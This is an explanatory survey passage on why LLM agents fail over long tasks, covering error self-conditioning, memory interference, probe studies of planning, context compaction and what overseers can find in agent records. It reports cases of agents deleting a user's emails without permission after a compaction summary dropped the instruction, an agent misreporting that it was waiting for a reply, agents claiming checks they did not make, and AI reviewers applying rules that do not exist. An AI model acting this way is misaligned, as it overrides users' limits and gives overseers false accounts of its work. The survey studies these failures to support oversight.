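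### Carrying out a plan someone else has made

Sinha and colleagues removed the need for planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then gave it one word per turn and asked for the running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the correct replies to "apple", "chair", "apple" are 12, 7 and 19.

Without written reasoning, nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its error rate had been constant, it would have been at most about 95% accurate per step, so its accuracy must have dropped after the first turn.

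To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a set share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models were less accurate than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length alone lowered their accuracy somewhat. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect with a correct history, but they too got worse as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. It resembles the drift in n-back, where a model that had given a few 1-back answers kept giving them.

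Self-conditioning means that a model's earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely. It can't cause the first mistake, so it doesn't affect the chance of a flawless run. It matters for tasks in which a model can still succeed after some mistakes or has time to repair them.

Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting old turns also helped models without thinking, since each new total needs only the previous total and the new word. Telling models to check their earlier answers was less useful because the checks used up the context and contained errors.

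The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. None of the models tested managed more than six without written steps. With written steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, that would be about one uncorrected mistake in 9,750 steps. These results are from 2025 and involve very simple steps, but they show that written reasoning lets this kind of model complete much longer calculations.

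### Which part fails first

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured several abilities separately within the same long run. Qwen3 8B processed a ledger of 400 records with thinking turned off. For each record, it had to write the next number in a count, add two integers, and say whether the record's code had appeared before.

The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps, and addition errors showed no clear increase, but recognition of repeated codes got worse. The model wrongly called a new code a repeat in 1 of 3,860 cases in the first 200 steps of each run, and in 39 of 3,740 cases in the last 200. Serval notes that this is compatible with proactive interference, since a growing number of old codes compete with the new one.

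This suggests that short memory tests are relevant to some of the errors in long runs. A test of interference could plausibly predict the recognition errors, but it would be a poor predictor of whether the counter stays correct, because the model updates the counter by reading its last value and adding one.

The counter went wrong in all 20 runs when Serval put irrelevant text before each record. In another experiment, Serval secretly added 10 to the counter in one of the model's earlier answers. The model continued from the wrong value in all 20 runs, although it could have counted the records again. When reminded of the true value before each record, it returned to the correct count within two steps.

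Studies of more realistic work also find that models carry wrong results forward. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests long data analyses, 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi K2.6's came from the length of the task. The most common kind was a correct step applied to a wrong earlier result, while failures to recall something were less frequent. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a simulated vending-machine business in which every model had some runs that fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the context was, so a shortage of memory is unlikely to be the main cause.

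### How far ahead the hidden states reach

If a model worked out its reasoning well before writing it, the text would be a late and possibly incomplete record. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for signs of this in Qwen3 32B and in a smaller model they had trained on their 12 tasks. At each point in the chain of thought, they used probes on the model's internal vectors to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning.

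In one task, the model had to say whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. With one digit left to count, the probes for Qwen3 gave the right answer a probability of 51%, which is about chance. Just after the last digit, they gave it 94%. On questions of general knowledge, the probes found some signs of the answer almost from the start, but their predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to reply without reasoning.

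In the smaller model, the probes' top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy declined for later tokens. The probes predicted the length of the reasoning poorly, except on tasks where that length depended mainly on the length of the question.

Xu and colleagues conclude that models look only a short way ahead. The counting result supports the narrower claim that the model hadn't finished the calculation before writing it out. That is reassuring for anyone who relies on the text, but the model may still have had a general plan. Someone who intends to count every digit, for example, has a complete plan but doesn't know the answer until the end. The poor predictions of later tokens and length are better evidence against detailed planning, at least in models of this size.

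### When the context fills up

In n-back and digit span, a transformer never loses the items. An agent on a long task can lose information, because its record of instructions, reasoning and tool results eventually becomes too long for the model to read. The software around the model then usually has it write a summary, deletes the full record and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, anything the summary leaves out does not reach the model in later steps.

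Compression can lose much of the information in a text. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), Claude compressed 2,000 facts about drugs to about a thirty-seventh of their length. It then answered 40% of 20 questions about them correctly and reported the rest as gone. This is a surprisingly high score, because the summary had room for only about 54 of the facts word for word. The model may have known some of the facts from training, or they may have been repetitive enough to compress well.

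Agents can often work around such losses. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, varied how early compaction happened while agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt programs and trained small models. The timing made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on reproducing papers with early compaction and about 0.60 with later compaction. In these tasks the goal stays the same and the agent's work is saved in files, so the agent can look up most of what the summary omits.

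Rules about how to work are usually not in those files. The program-building task came with three rules against cheating, including a ban on using the internet. This is how many of the three were missing from the summaries on average:

| Summary | Rules missing |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 |
| 10th | 1.93 |
| 15th | 2.41 |
| 30th | 2.65 |

The first summary kept 69% of the rules. If each later summary had also kept 69% of what remained, fewer than 3% of the rules would have been left after the tenth, but 36% were. A likely reason is that these percentages are averages over models that lose rules at different rates, much as Zhao's argument mixes easy and hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

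Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from real coding sessions. The next summary left out 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after an agent loses such an instruction. They told an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until the user said so. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without permission in 30 afterwards. The summary had omitted the instruction in 28 of those 30 sessions, so the loss was probably the main cause. Something else also contributed, because the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the user repeated the instruction after compaction.

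In their larger tests, summaries kept an average of 17% of such instructions, compared with 81% in Salle and colleagues' real sessions. The lower figure comes mostly from smaller open models and from instructions inserted once into long, often unrelated conversations. Users of a coding agent are more likely to repeat their instructions and to tie them closely to the work. Keeping the instructions in a list separate from the summary raised retention above 90%, so how much an agent retains depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself.

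### What an overseer can find in the text

Wang, Wen and colleagues (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the run's text contradicted the agents' mistaken belief before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. Errors typically entered in the first fifth of the run. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the wrong information. Claude annotated the runs and no person checked a sample of the annotations, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

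One agent outside this sample had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A reader of the log could spot each of these mistakes. Other failures need different evidence:

| Failure | Where an overseer can find it |
|---|---|
| A wrong total or counter | In the text, by recalculating it |
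| A claim that contradicts earlier evidence | In the text, by reading the whole run |
| A rule missing from a summary | In the full record from before compaction |
| A check that the agent says it made but didn't | In the logs of its tool calls |
| A lasting change to another system | In that system |
| Steps that become less reliable over time | In scores for each step, or the same task at several lengths |
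| Reasoning that the model never writes down | In tests without written steps and studies of its internals |

A rule lost in compaction is particularly easy to overlook because the text that follows can be consistent with the summary. An overseer who reads only the agent's current context can't know that the user once forbade an action.

A model reviewing a text can miss even errors that are visible in it. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that these models miss small factual errors and rule violations in long records, and also mark correct steps as wrong because they apply rules that don't exist.

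Some failures have nothing to do with the model's reasoning or memory. In one collection that Wang, Wen and colleagues used, the model provider's content filter stopped 26 of 58 runs. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. People who had labelled these runs earlier usually blamed one of the agents.
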